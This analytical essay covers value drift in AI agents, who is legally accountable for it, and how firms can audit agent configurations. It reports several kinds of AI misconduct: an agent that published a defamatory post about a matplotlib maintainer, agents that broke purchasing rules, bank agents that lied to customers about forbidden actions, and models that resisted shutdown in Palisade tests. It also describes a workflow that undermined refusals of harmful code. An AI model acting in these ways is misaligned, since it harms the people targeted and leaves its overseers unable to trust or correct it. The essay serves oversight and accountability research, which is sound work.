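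Repeated losses are different because they tend to go in one direction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly (2026)* examined real programming sessions and found that shortening the conversation drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. The agent can recover the goal by re-reading its files, but the rules may exist only in the conversation. Each lost rule returns in the next session, but an agent that shortens its conversation several times over hours of work will still favour finishing the task over keeping to its limits, in session after session and on every kind of task. The test therefore counts the practice of shortening conversations as a change of values, but not each individual loss.

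Chen also had one model make decisions from another model's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 8 of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's. An agent can thus acquire a lasting tendency to overstep its limits when its software uses a different model to write summaries, even if the same model still places the orders.

### Requiring that nobody approved it

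Value drift, as defined at the start, is a change that nobody decided on or approved. Lack of approval distinguishes drift from a deliberate change, but it shouldn't be part of the test for whether values changed at all. If it were, the operator's own instructions would never count. That would exclude most of the trivial cases, but it would also exclude the prompt edit in the invented example, which is a strange result because that edit was the only step at which the agent's conduct changed.

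Approval is hard to apply to the agent's edits of its own character file, even as a test for drift alone. OpenClaw's template requires the agent to report such an edit to the user but doesn't require it to ask first. Suppose the agent reports in April that its character file now describes it as a quick buyer, and the manager reads the message and does nothing. Hardly any such edits are drift if silence counts as approval, but nearly all are if approval must be explicit, including those the manager likes.

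Even when a person approves every change, it can be unclear whether the agent's values have drifted. Tallam argues that agents that modify themselves typically fail through a series of locally reasonable updates that add up to a course nobody authorised. Suppose the agent proposes five exceptions to the rule about references: for small orders, urgent orders, suppliers an employee has recommended, subsidiaries of known suppliers, and suppliers with good online ratings. The manager approves each one. Each exception lowers the share of new suppliers that the agent checks by 6 percentage points, so the share falls from 90% to 60%, but she may never have considered the total fall of 30 points. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether the firm judges each step or the total change.

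The silent upgrade also raises the question of whose approval matters. The provider decided to release the new model, but the firm didn't know about it, so what the provider chose was drift from the firm's point of view. The provider may not have chosen all the effects either, since a company can decide to release a better model without deciding that it should prefer products in the top row.

### Ascribing values to each layer separately

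Another solution is to judge each of Tallam's five layers separately instead of looking for a single bearer of values. Tallam points out that editing the character file changes an instruction, while changing the weights changes what interprets it. One could then speak of the model's values, the character file's values and the memory's values, and say which of them changed. The notes about pleased employees would count as a change in the memory layer, which answers the objection to the weights view. The port strike would count only as a temporary instruction, which answers the objection to the whole-system view.

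This works well for most rows of the table but fails where layers depend on one another. In the invented example, the prompt and the weights both changed and the rate fell by 30 points, but how much of the fall is attributed to each depends on which change is counted first. Tallam recognises that layers interact, and suggests that one layer dominates an agent's behaviour at any given time. In the example, the prompt had a strong influence before the fine-tuning and none after it. The firm couldn't learn this from the files from each date, so the separate scores would not be enough and it would have to test the assembled agent.

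The added reviewer is harder to classify, because orchestration code isn't one of the five layers. In the closest experiment, Shao and colleagues started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and let an optimiser revise the workflow over 20 rounds to raise scores on coding tasks. The best workflow made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. The system's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model itself was unchanged.

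Simple arithmetic suggests how this could happen. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the combining step prefers any answer to a refusal. The whole system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

P(system refuses) = p³ = 0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% in the experiment. The match may be partly luck, since three attempts at one request by the same model are unlikely to be independent. But Shao and colleagues report that the combining step tended to select more detailed solutions, even when they were more dangerous. A reviewer that can block orders has the opposite effect. If the buyer proposes a forbidden order in 10% of cases and the reviewer blocks half, the agent places forbidden orders in 5% of cases, though each call behaves as it did before.

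One could count orchestration code as a sixth layer whose combining step prioritizes detail over refusal, but the strength of that priority depends on the model. If each attempt refused 99% of the time, three attempts would still all refuse about 97% of the time, so the workflow would rarely change the outcome. *ValueFlow (2026)* tracks how a shift in one agent's expressed values spreads through a group of agents, and similarly concludes that aligning each agent separately isn't enough, because the shift's effect depends on how the agents are connected.

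There is also a conceptual difficulty, because a layer can store values without being the thing that has them. Beckmann and Butlin cite the philosopher Register, who asks which parts of an AI system could have interests and argues that an entity needs a basic level of coherence in its desires or values. Notes from forty sessions lack that coherence until a model reads them. The layers are best understood as places where a change is stored.

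The three repairs work better together than separately. Persistence across tasks helps to decide whether the agent's values changed, approval determines whether the change was drift, and the layers show where to look for it. By this combined test, the port strike isn't a change of values. The prompt edit that puts delivery dates first is a change but not drift. The accumulated notes are both a change and drift if the agent keeps skipping references for all kinds of goods. The silent upgrade is drift for the firm if the new model ranks caution lower across its purchases. The supplier directory is new information unless it also alters how much the agent cares about references. Losing a single rule doesn't count as a change of values, but a practice of shortening conversations that regularly loses such rules does.

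The test still needs thresholds for how many kinds of task a change must affect and how long the effect must last. The definition of values doesn't include them, and a firm that picked them after seeing the June orders could get whichever verdict it preferred.

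## Who is accountable for a change in each part

When an agent harms someone, the victim needs to know who is responsible, whether or not the agent's values have changed. Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026) describes a case from that month. An account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, recognised the offer as the work of an AI agent and rejected it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

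### An agent's attack and its anonymous operator

Six days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's character file. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders, submit code, answer comments and blog about its work, and sent it messages of only five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

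The character file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It encourages strong opinions, and its instructions are not to back down when right and always to support free speech. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and it leaves everything else open. The file doesn't mention attacking people or contain any of the elaborate tricks users rely on to get around a model's safety training. Shambaugh thought its most remarkable feature was how ordinary it was.

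Nobody has established who wrote the combative lines. The agent itself wrote in a post about the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a person, while other lines read like AI output. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing firm were added or changed. The file still included the OpenClaw template's invitation for the agent to revise it. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and could have picked up new attitudes there.

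Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Part of his evidence came from the agent's record on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could send messages throughout, so a short instruction can't be ruled out.

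Much of the rest depends on an unsigned statement in which the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Between those denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". That is probably a slip for "did not", but nobody has logs of the agent's messages to check. The published character file matched a copy that the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, but both copies came from the operator's side. The operator also claimed to have switched among models from several providers so that no company would see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats this claim, but neither the article nor the statement identifies the model that wrote the post.

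If the statement is true, control over the agent was divided as follows.

| Part | Who controlled it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Several unnamed model providers | Each could see only the requests that reached its own model |
| Character file | The operator and the agent, starting from OpenClaw's template | The operator could read the file at any time |
| Memory store, including anything kept from Moltbook | Mostly the agent | The operator could read or delete it |
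| Tools and accounts | The operator | The operator knew that the agent could publish without review |
| Orchestration code | OpenClaw's developers, with schedules that the agent set on the operator's instructions | The developers knew that agents could edit their own files, but not what this one was doing |

The operator had some control over everything except the weights and the underlying code, and left the agent free to edit the file and publish the results. The operator's responsibility therefore doesn't depend much on whether the agent wrote the line about standing firm. The operator could also have required approval for each post, withdrawn the accounts or switched the agent off, so the agent was wrong to argue, in a comment quoted on The Shamblog, that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

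The model providers' responsibility is harder to judge. Perhaps none of them saw enough to recognise a campaign, but one of them received the request that produced the attack. A model that writes a personal attack under such a mild character file may have a fault in its weights, and its provider could have trained it to decline. But nobody can hold that provider accountable without knowing which one it was.

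### Thin and thick identity

Shambaugh knew in detail what the agent had done but not whom to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of thin identity, which means connecting an AI system's act to the human who should answer for it. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that courts can penalize the one that acted badly. This requires the law to settle which entity holds the goals, and philosophers disagree about that.

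Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to hold both AI agents and the people who use them accountable. If a Wal-Mart employee commits murder, they argue, a court might hold the company liable for encouraging him or for hiring him carelessly. But managers often can't see such a crime coming, so the law also needs to be able to punish the employee, who can prevent it by not committing it. People who use AI agents are often in the managers' position, because supervising every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

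An example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the need for thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them. Similarly, shutting down one of a purchasing agent's forty sessions would not deter the agent if all its sessions shared an aim, but it might if each session cared only about its own task.

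Their proposal is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. It would work like this:

1. The owner's identity and the company's public key, a code for checking its digital signatures, go into an official register.
2. The owner gives the matching private key to an AI system that acts as manager.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
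4. Anyone who deals with the agent checks its token against the register, and a transaction outside the token's limits fails.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the signature back to the company and its owner.

Every act under a valid token would count as the company's own, so the company couldn't argue that a helper had exceeded its authority. For thin identity, this design solves most of Shambaugh's problem. GitHub could have refused an agent without credentials, and a court could have ordered the register to name the owner. Browsers already use this technology, in the form of certificates, to verify websites. But few people who want to stay anonymous would register voluntarily, and Arbel and colleagues accept that the law would eventually have to require registration.

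Thick identity is supposed to follow from the company's need for money. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the company's assets pay for it, so the manager has reason to give broad authority only to systems that share its goals. Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare prices for the ride to the airport but not choose the destination. Companies whose managers misjudge their helpers lose their money and close. According to Arbel and colleagues, the surviving companies would behave like single agents with steady goals, even though nobody had worked out which copies shared which goals.

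### The case for dividing duties among humans

The legal scholar Jack Balkin takes the opposing view. Arbel and colleagues quote his 2015 argument that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems create benefits or cause injuries. In a 2024 essay, he and Ian Ayres describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions and propose judging the people who design and use them by objective standards of conduct, an approach for which thin identity is enough.

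The attack on Shambaugh fits Balkin's approach well. One person gave the agent a public blog and could have prevented the harm by reading a single post, and a penalty on the agent would have added little. A-corps would also have trouble protecting strangers, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that an A-corp with assets A causes harm H and has a probability p of having to pay. Its expected penalty is

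p × min(H, A)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. If the harm is €200,000, the probability is one half and the company owns €5,000, the expected penalty is €2,500. It would be €100,000 if the company could pay for the whole harm. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability at first, partly to encourage registration. They point out that courts could still pursue owners who had given their companies too little capital, and they are willing to abandon the limit if experience shows that they should. Business partners could also refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but Shambaugh never chose to deal with the agent that attacked him.

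It is also doubtful whether a fine would influence an agent. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent doesn't need to feel fear to be deterred, as long as it pursues goals and learns that a penalty would obstruct them. But an agent with fixed weights learns of a penalty only if the software puts it in the agent's context. If the purchasing agent's firm paid a fine and the memory search then missed the note about it, the agent would place the next order as before. Competition between companies wouldn't correct harms that nobody traces, since these cost the responsible company nothing.

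Other critics worry about the power that A-corps would give to AI systems. Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such businesses would mostly serve crime. An AI system might also behave well until it had gathered enough resources to act against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp holds openly. This reply holds only if courts can still enforce their orders.

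Balkin's view has difficulty with cases in which everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the firm tests its purchasing agent and reads the agent's notes every week, but a new model then interprets an old note in a way that leads the agent to cheat a supplier. If liability requires carelessness, the supplier recovers nothing. Strict liability, which makes a party pay regardless of fault, would solve this without treating the agent as a legal person. It would not help a victim whose only possible defendants are bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify, though A-corps would help in some of those cases.

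### How the EU AI Act divides an agent

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than most writing on agents does, to mean whoever develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under their own name. One agent may therefore have a model provider and a separate system provider. An organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a "deployer", which roughly corresponds to an operator. Prompts, character files and memory stores have no category of their own and count as parts of the system.

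The heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Ordering motors is not on the list, so most of these rules would not apply to the purchasing agent. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the start date for the listed high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

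A company that modifies a general-purpose model can itself become a model provider, with duties limited to its modification. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission proposed an indicative test based on the computation used in training:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_orig is the compute used to train the original model, and C_mod is the compute used to modify it. If the modifier can't find out or estimate C_orig, it instead uses one third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's most demanding class, or one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

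A change to a prompt, a character file or a memory store involves no training, so its C_mod is zero and it never meets the test. Hardly any fine-tuning meets it either. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/500,000 of what the test requires if the original model took 10²⁵. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made a model praise dictators. The test measures how much computation a modification used, which is a poor guide to how far it changed the model's values.

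For high-risk systems, the Act has a different test, called substantial modification. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it has this form:

M = ¬F ∧ (C ∨ P)

A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Under Article 25, an outside party that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the original provider must cooperate with the new one.

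This test looks at the effects of a change, so it can apply to any part of an agent. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) considers a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses the tool to judge its own staff for promotion, gives it performance and attendance records, and adds an analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. He is less sure whether it would be one if the retailer only adjusted the scoring in the vendor's settings, though this can change the risks without altering any code or training data. The following table applies both tests to a hiring agent.

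| Change | Does the modifier become a model provider? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer fine-tunes the model on last year's applications | Almost never | Yes, if the vendor did not foresee it and it affects compliance, for example by making rankings less accurate for older applicants |
| The vendor replaces the model with another company's | No, the new model already has a provider | Depends on whether the vendor's assessment covered such updates |
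| The retailer adds a prompt line telling the agent to assess current staff | No | Probably, since the purpose changes |
| The agent rewrites its own character file | No | Possibly, though no person made the change |
| Notes accumulate in the memory store | No | Usually not, if the vendor described this learning in its assessment |

Accountability is hardest to assign in the last two rows. Article 25 transfers duties to a person or organisation that makes a modification, but here the agent makes it. If no outside party is responsible, the duties stay with the original provider. The Act also exempts continued learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define what they assess. A provider could therefore describe the agent's memory broadly, and much of the later drift would count as foreseen. It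 is unclear whether authorities would accept a vague description, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these rules.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and others use that estimate, including one that raises the alarm when a patient's condition worsens. If the first system's vendor updates it under a plan declared in advance, the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system, though unchanged, may now receive estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, and may perform worse. The hospital's systems as a whole have become riskier, even though none has changed enough to trigger new duties. The same can happen inside an agent when a model update changes how it reads its notes.

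An agent that acts on its own may also change its purpose. Suppose the purchasing agent begins to rate employees in its notes by how sensible their requests are, and the managers consult these ratings at annual reviews. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, and the managers arguably changed the agent's purpose when they started to rely on the ratings. But if the agent itself used the ratings to decide whose requests to fulfil first, no person would have chosen the new purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

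The Act would also have done little about MJ Rathbun. The definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist's social experiment would probably be excluded, so the person with the most control over the agent would have no duties as its deployer. National defamation laws could still apply. Since nobody has published the operator's location, it isn't clear that European law applies.

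### Liability for updates and learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including software that runs as an online service. Only individuals can claim, so a firm that lost money on its agent's orders could not use the directive. It covers only certain losses, mainly injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. Shambaugh could not have used it for damage to his reputation alone, although medically recognised psychological harm would count.

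Under older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications, if these are within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of its ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

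Suppose a family buys a household assistant whose notes record, week after week, how pleased they are when it tidies their files. In its tenth month, it deletes their photographs. The assistant's maker can't avoid liability just because the notes accumulated after the sale, since it designed the memory and can still update the software. If the model was a defective component, its provider may be liable as well, and the family can claim the full amount from either company without having to determine whether the weights or the notes were the main cause. If the family had rewritten the character file to put tidiness above everything else, a court could reduce their compensation.

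The directive does not clearly cover everything that can carry an agent's values. Information as such is not a product, so a character file that a stranger shares online may fall outside the rules, while the same text inside a commercial assistant is part of a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge was insufficient to reveal the defect while the product was under their control. That defence becomes harder to use as researchers publish experiments in which harmless notes make agents less safe.

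### Control over the carrier

Under these European rules, accountability depends on who made a change, who could have foreseen it and who could have corrected it. None of the rules requires a court to decide what holds an agent's values. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act, follows the same principle in a new ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals list safeguards in both the weights, such as data cleaning and refusal training, and the harness, such as prompt design and filters. A provider that keeps effective control through a website may have to follow up reports of misuse, while for open-source releases the measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. Deployers violate the ban only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose.

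A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to decide which controller should have acted. A party is careless if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose that one unreviewed blog post in a thousand by an agent like MJ Rathbun defames someone, at a cost of €20,000. The expected harm is €20 per post. If reading a post costs the operator €3 of time, the operator should read it. A model provider can also ask whether better training would cost less than the harm it prevents across all the agents that run on the model. Both may have been careless, and neither calculation depends on whether the agent, its persona or its weights valued standing firm over being fair.

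This approach gives people a reason to give up control. The operator of MJ Rathbun told the agent not to ask for guidance and, by the operator's own account, kept any single company from seeing the full picture. If the law counted only the control that people exercise, such choices would reduce their liability. Liability should instead depend on the control that a party had or could reasonably have kept, which is close to the directive's reference to the ability to supply updates.

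Knowing who controlled each part also doesn't settle how to divide accountability in some cases. In the invented example of the certified supplier, the operator and the provider each controlled a carrier, and no test could show how much of the fall in certified orders each one caused. Letting the victim claim the full amount from either company, as the directive does in the cases it covers, protects the victim and leaves the two companies to agree on a split in their contract.

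Where an agent's goals reside does matter when someone wants to influence the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which committed to preserving the weights of retired models partly because models might act to avoid shutdown. The commitment can reassure an agent only if the preserved weights share its goals. If those goals belong to a single conversation or depend on a memory store, saving the weights won't help. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down did so more when the prompt described the computer as hosting their only copy. This suggests that what a model treats as its own survival can depend on the text it receives, so a promise to preserve its weights may not reassure it.

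The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun is answerable for the attack, including any compensation, even if the agent wrote every combative line in its own character file, because the operator let it edit the file and publish posts the operator hadn't read. Whether a model provider shares the blame depends on which company's model wrote the post, and the operator may be the only person who can find out whose it was.

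## What has to be audited

Outsiders cannot examine the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but a firm that wants to know whether its purchasing agent still puts references before speed can keep records and run tests. What an auditor should examine depends on where she thinks the agent's values are.

| View | What the auditor examines | What she would report about March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's choices in many contexts, and its activations if the provider allows it | The model is the same, so there is nothing new to examine |
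| Text | The system prompt, character file and notes | The notes about pleased employees are new, but reading them doesn't reveal how much they matter |
| Conversation or thread | A sample of sessions from start to finish | June sessions favour speed, although no session changed its ranking |
| Whole system | The complete configuration, run on test orders | The agent asks for references less often, and swapping parts can show why |

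An auditor who wants to predict the agent's orders has to run the model inside its harness, whichever view she holds. The weights view would allow the cheapest audit if one examination of a model could serve every firm that rents it. But on the conditional reading, a model's values are its whole pattern of responses, so the auditor also has to know which contexts each firm's harness produces, and only the firm can supply them. Reading the files is easy but can mislead her, since in June the character file still described a careful buyer.

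### What developers and bank supervisors examine now

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. According to Gringras, the standard safety scores in these reports come from direct calls to the model, without a harness. Developers also test their models as agents, but in harnesses of their own choosing, and a system card can't cover the notes of a firm that rents the model later. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Because that interval runs from useless to very good, Gringras advises against deciding whether to deploy a model based on one such number.

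Banks have older and more detailed rules for checking models, which are a useful comparison even for a manufacturer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It divides validation into assessing whether a model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It also recommends an inventory of models and expects banks to validate a vendor's product even if the vendor withholds the code and data. Most of this would suit an agent, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management.

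The guidance wouldn't fit AI agents even without the footnote, because it defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, whereas an agent may send a payment. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The UK's rules have no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its principles cover vendor models and models built with any technology, and they cover AI to the extent that firms use it in models. A bank therefore has to decide whether its customer-service agent counts as a model. The regulator amended the statement in April 2026 through its procedure for low-impact changes.

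Huyut argues that rules of this kind cover the model alone, which isn't what banks deploy, and that banks should validate each pair of model and harness. At the simulated bank, the largest gap between two models in the same harness was 7.7 percentage points. Changing the harness made a bigger difference for two of the four models.

US supervisors have since begun to look at agents. In October, three federal regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group of state regulators published questions and risk tiers for its examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

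On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The OCC ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong and how much authority the system has. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's recognition that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour. This is close to treating the configuration as what has to be audited. However, the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*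 (2026) describes its wording as largely permissive, using "may" and "could" rather than "must".

### A thousand configurations and one test

Suppose the purchasing agent has four available versions of each of five parts: the weights, system prompt, character file, tools and orchestration code. The number of configurations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024.

If the auditor ran each of the 1,024 configurations 300 times, at two minutes a run, the 307,200 runs would take 427 days one after another. The memory store changes daily, so it has no fixed set of versions. If the firm saved a copy of it once a week for a quarter, the 13 copies would raise the number of configurations to 13,312 and the testing time to more than fifteen years.

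The figure of 300 runs comes from a simple calculation. If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, p_max is 0.99% at 95% confidence. This means that an agent that fails more than 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure less than once in twenty tests. A firm that places 200 orders a week could still have two bad orders every week with an agent that passed. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a single failure in 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

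The runs also have to be independent. Huyut's models ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the output, so sending one of them the same order 300 times would have been hardly more informative than sending it once. The auditor needs 300 different orders of the kinds that employees really send. Some of the bank's rules in Huyut's tests concerned the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing an account balance. With the plain tool loop, no agent broke such a rule in 144 episodes, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of violations for the four models together. Each model ran only 36 of those episodes, so the bound for a single model is about 8%. Even 8% is too low, because the 36 cases included rewordings of the same situations.

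A clean result also applies only to tasks like those in the test. In Huyut's first pilot, which had 560 episodes, agents handled 97.3% to 100% of cases correctly in every harness. Huyut then lengthened the manual from eleven sections to forty, gave calendar dates where the pilot had stated the number of days, and added requests with several parts and a follow-up from the customer. With the same models and harnesses, the share of correct cases fell to between 87% and 92%. A bank that had relied on the pilot alone would have approved agents that couldn't apply a 14-day deadline.

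The firm doesn't need to test all 1,024 configurations. Starting from the one in use and replacing one part at a time takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16. These 16 miss faults that appear only when two new versions are combined. To catch those, software testers use a different set of 16, called an orthogonal array, in which every version of each part occurs exactly once with every version of each other part. But several parts differ between any two of its configurations, which makes it hard to tell which part caused a change. The purchasing firm wants to explain the June orders, so replacing one part at a time is the better choice.

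### An audit of the purchasing agent

The audit begins with an inventory that lists every part of the agent, its version, the date of its last change and who or what made that change. For the weights, the firm should record the provider's dated version name, which would reveal a silent upgrade. For text files, it should record a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The inventory should also include tool descriptions from outside vendors and settings such as reasoning effort.

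The entries should come from the running system, not its documentation. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) audited the configuration of their own harness for small models on personal computers and found four defects that 625 automatic tests had missed. In one, a whitelist silently dropped a section of the settings. In another, the documentation described an exact check on the fixed part of the prompt that the code didn't perform. In each case, a test had checked a property close to the one that broke. Their version records also showed that three mechanisms in the harness's later description didn't exist in release 1.5.0, which they used for their largest comparison, so those mechanisms can't explain the comparison's results.

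Next, each time the agent does something consequential, such as placing an order with a new supplier, the software should save the context the model received together with the resulting action. The memory store alone isn't enough, because a stored rule may not have been in the context when the agent acted. The persistence scores in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, for example, require records of which rules were active at each step. Conversations alone aren't enough either, because in 26% of violations the bank's agents denied to the customer that they had taken the forbidden action. These records need little storage, since a context of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes and 10,000 orders a year would need about two gigabytes.

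With this log, the auditor can count the hurried orders that had both the page about the careful buyer and the notes about pleased employees in context. She can also replay a decision by sending the saved context to the same model fifty times and counting how often it orders without references. If it does so in 45 of the 50 replays, the order was typical of the agent in that situation, but if it does so in only 2, the order was unusual and she has less reason to look for a cause in the notes.

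Each replay covers a single decision. To find out which part caused the general change, the auditor runs the March and June configurations on the same test orders, in a copy of the firm's systems that sends nothing to real suppliers. She then replaces one part at a time, but only the parts that the inventory shows have changed. If these are the notes, the system prompt and the orchestration code, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of March and June versions. It is practical to run all eight. If she ran only some of them, the share of the change assigned to each part could depend on which part she swapped first.

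An audit has to swap the code around an agent as well as read its instructions. Wang and Huang switched off five of the six checks that their software makes when an agent reports that it has finished. On 18 tasks, the average quality score fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, and putting the same instruction into the text of the task did not close the gap. The program that scores the agents also has to be tested. Huyut ran 22 tests with handwritten records on the program that scored the bank's agents. The purchasing firm can write and test a similar program to check, for example, whether the agent e-mailed a referee before it placed the order.

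The number of test orders needed depends on the size of the change the firm wants to detect. With 300 orders per configuration, a fall in reference checks from 90% to 60% would almost certainly be detected. But if the fall came in five steps of 6 points, one for each of five approved exceptions to the rule, a test of the first step, from 90% to 84%, would miss the difference about four times in ten at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor should therefore compare each new configuration with the March one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

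After these comparisons comes the restore test. The firm puts back the March version of every part, runs the same orders and checks whether the agent's conduct returns to what it was. Tallam's hysteresis ratio measures this. If the conduct doesn't return, the inventory must be incomplete, because the same context and the same weights give the same probabilities. Perhaps a vendor has re-ranked its supplier directory, or the provider has changed the model behind an unchanged name. The firm can also find that it can't run the test because the provider has withdrawn the March model, and it should learn that before an emergency. Banks have a similar reason to rehearse, since National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists procedures for suspending a system and reversing its harmful actions among the points that examiners may consider.

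Finally, the firm needs a list of changes that make the old results out of date.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider releases or withdraws a model version | All 300 orders |
| Anyone edits the system prompt or the character file, including the agent | Orders in which caution and speed conflict |
| A vendor changes a tool's description or its ranking of results | Orders that use the tool |
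| An update changes how the software searches notes, shortens conversations or sets reasoning effort | Long sessions, checking that the rule about references stays in the context |
| The agent has written 500 new notes, or a month has passed | Conflict orders, compared with March |
| The firm raises the spending limit or gives the agent a new purpose | New orders written for that purpose |

The figure of 500 notes is arbitrary, and a firm that finds no change after several rounds could raise it. Software can detect most of the other changes automatically. Mingbird's release process, for example, stops if the estimated length of the fixed prompt changes. A rewording that left the estimated length the same would pass this check, so comparing hashes is safer.

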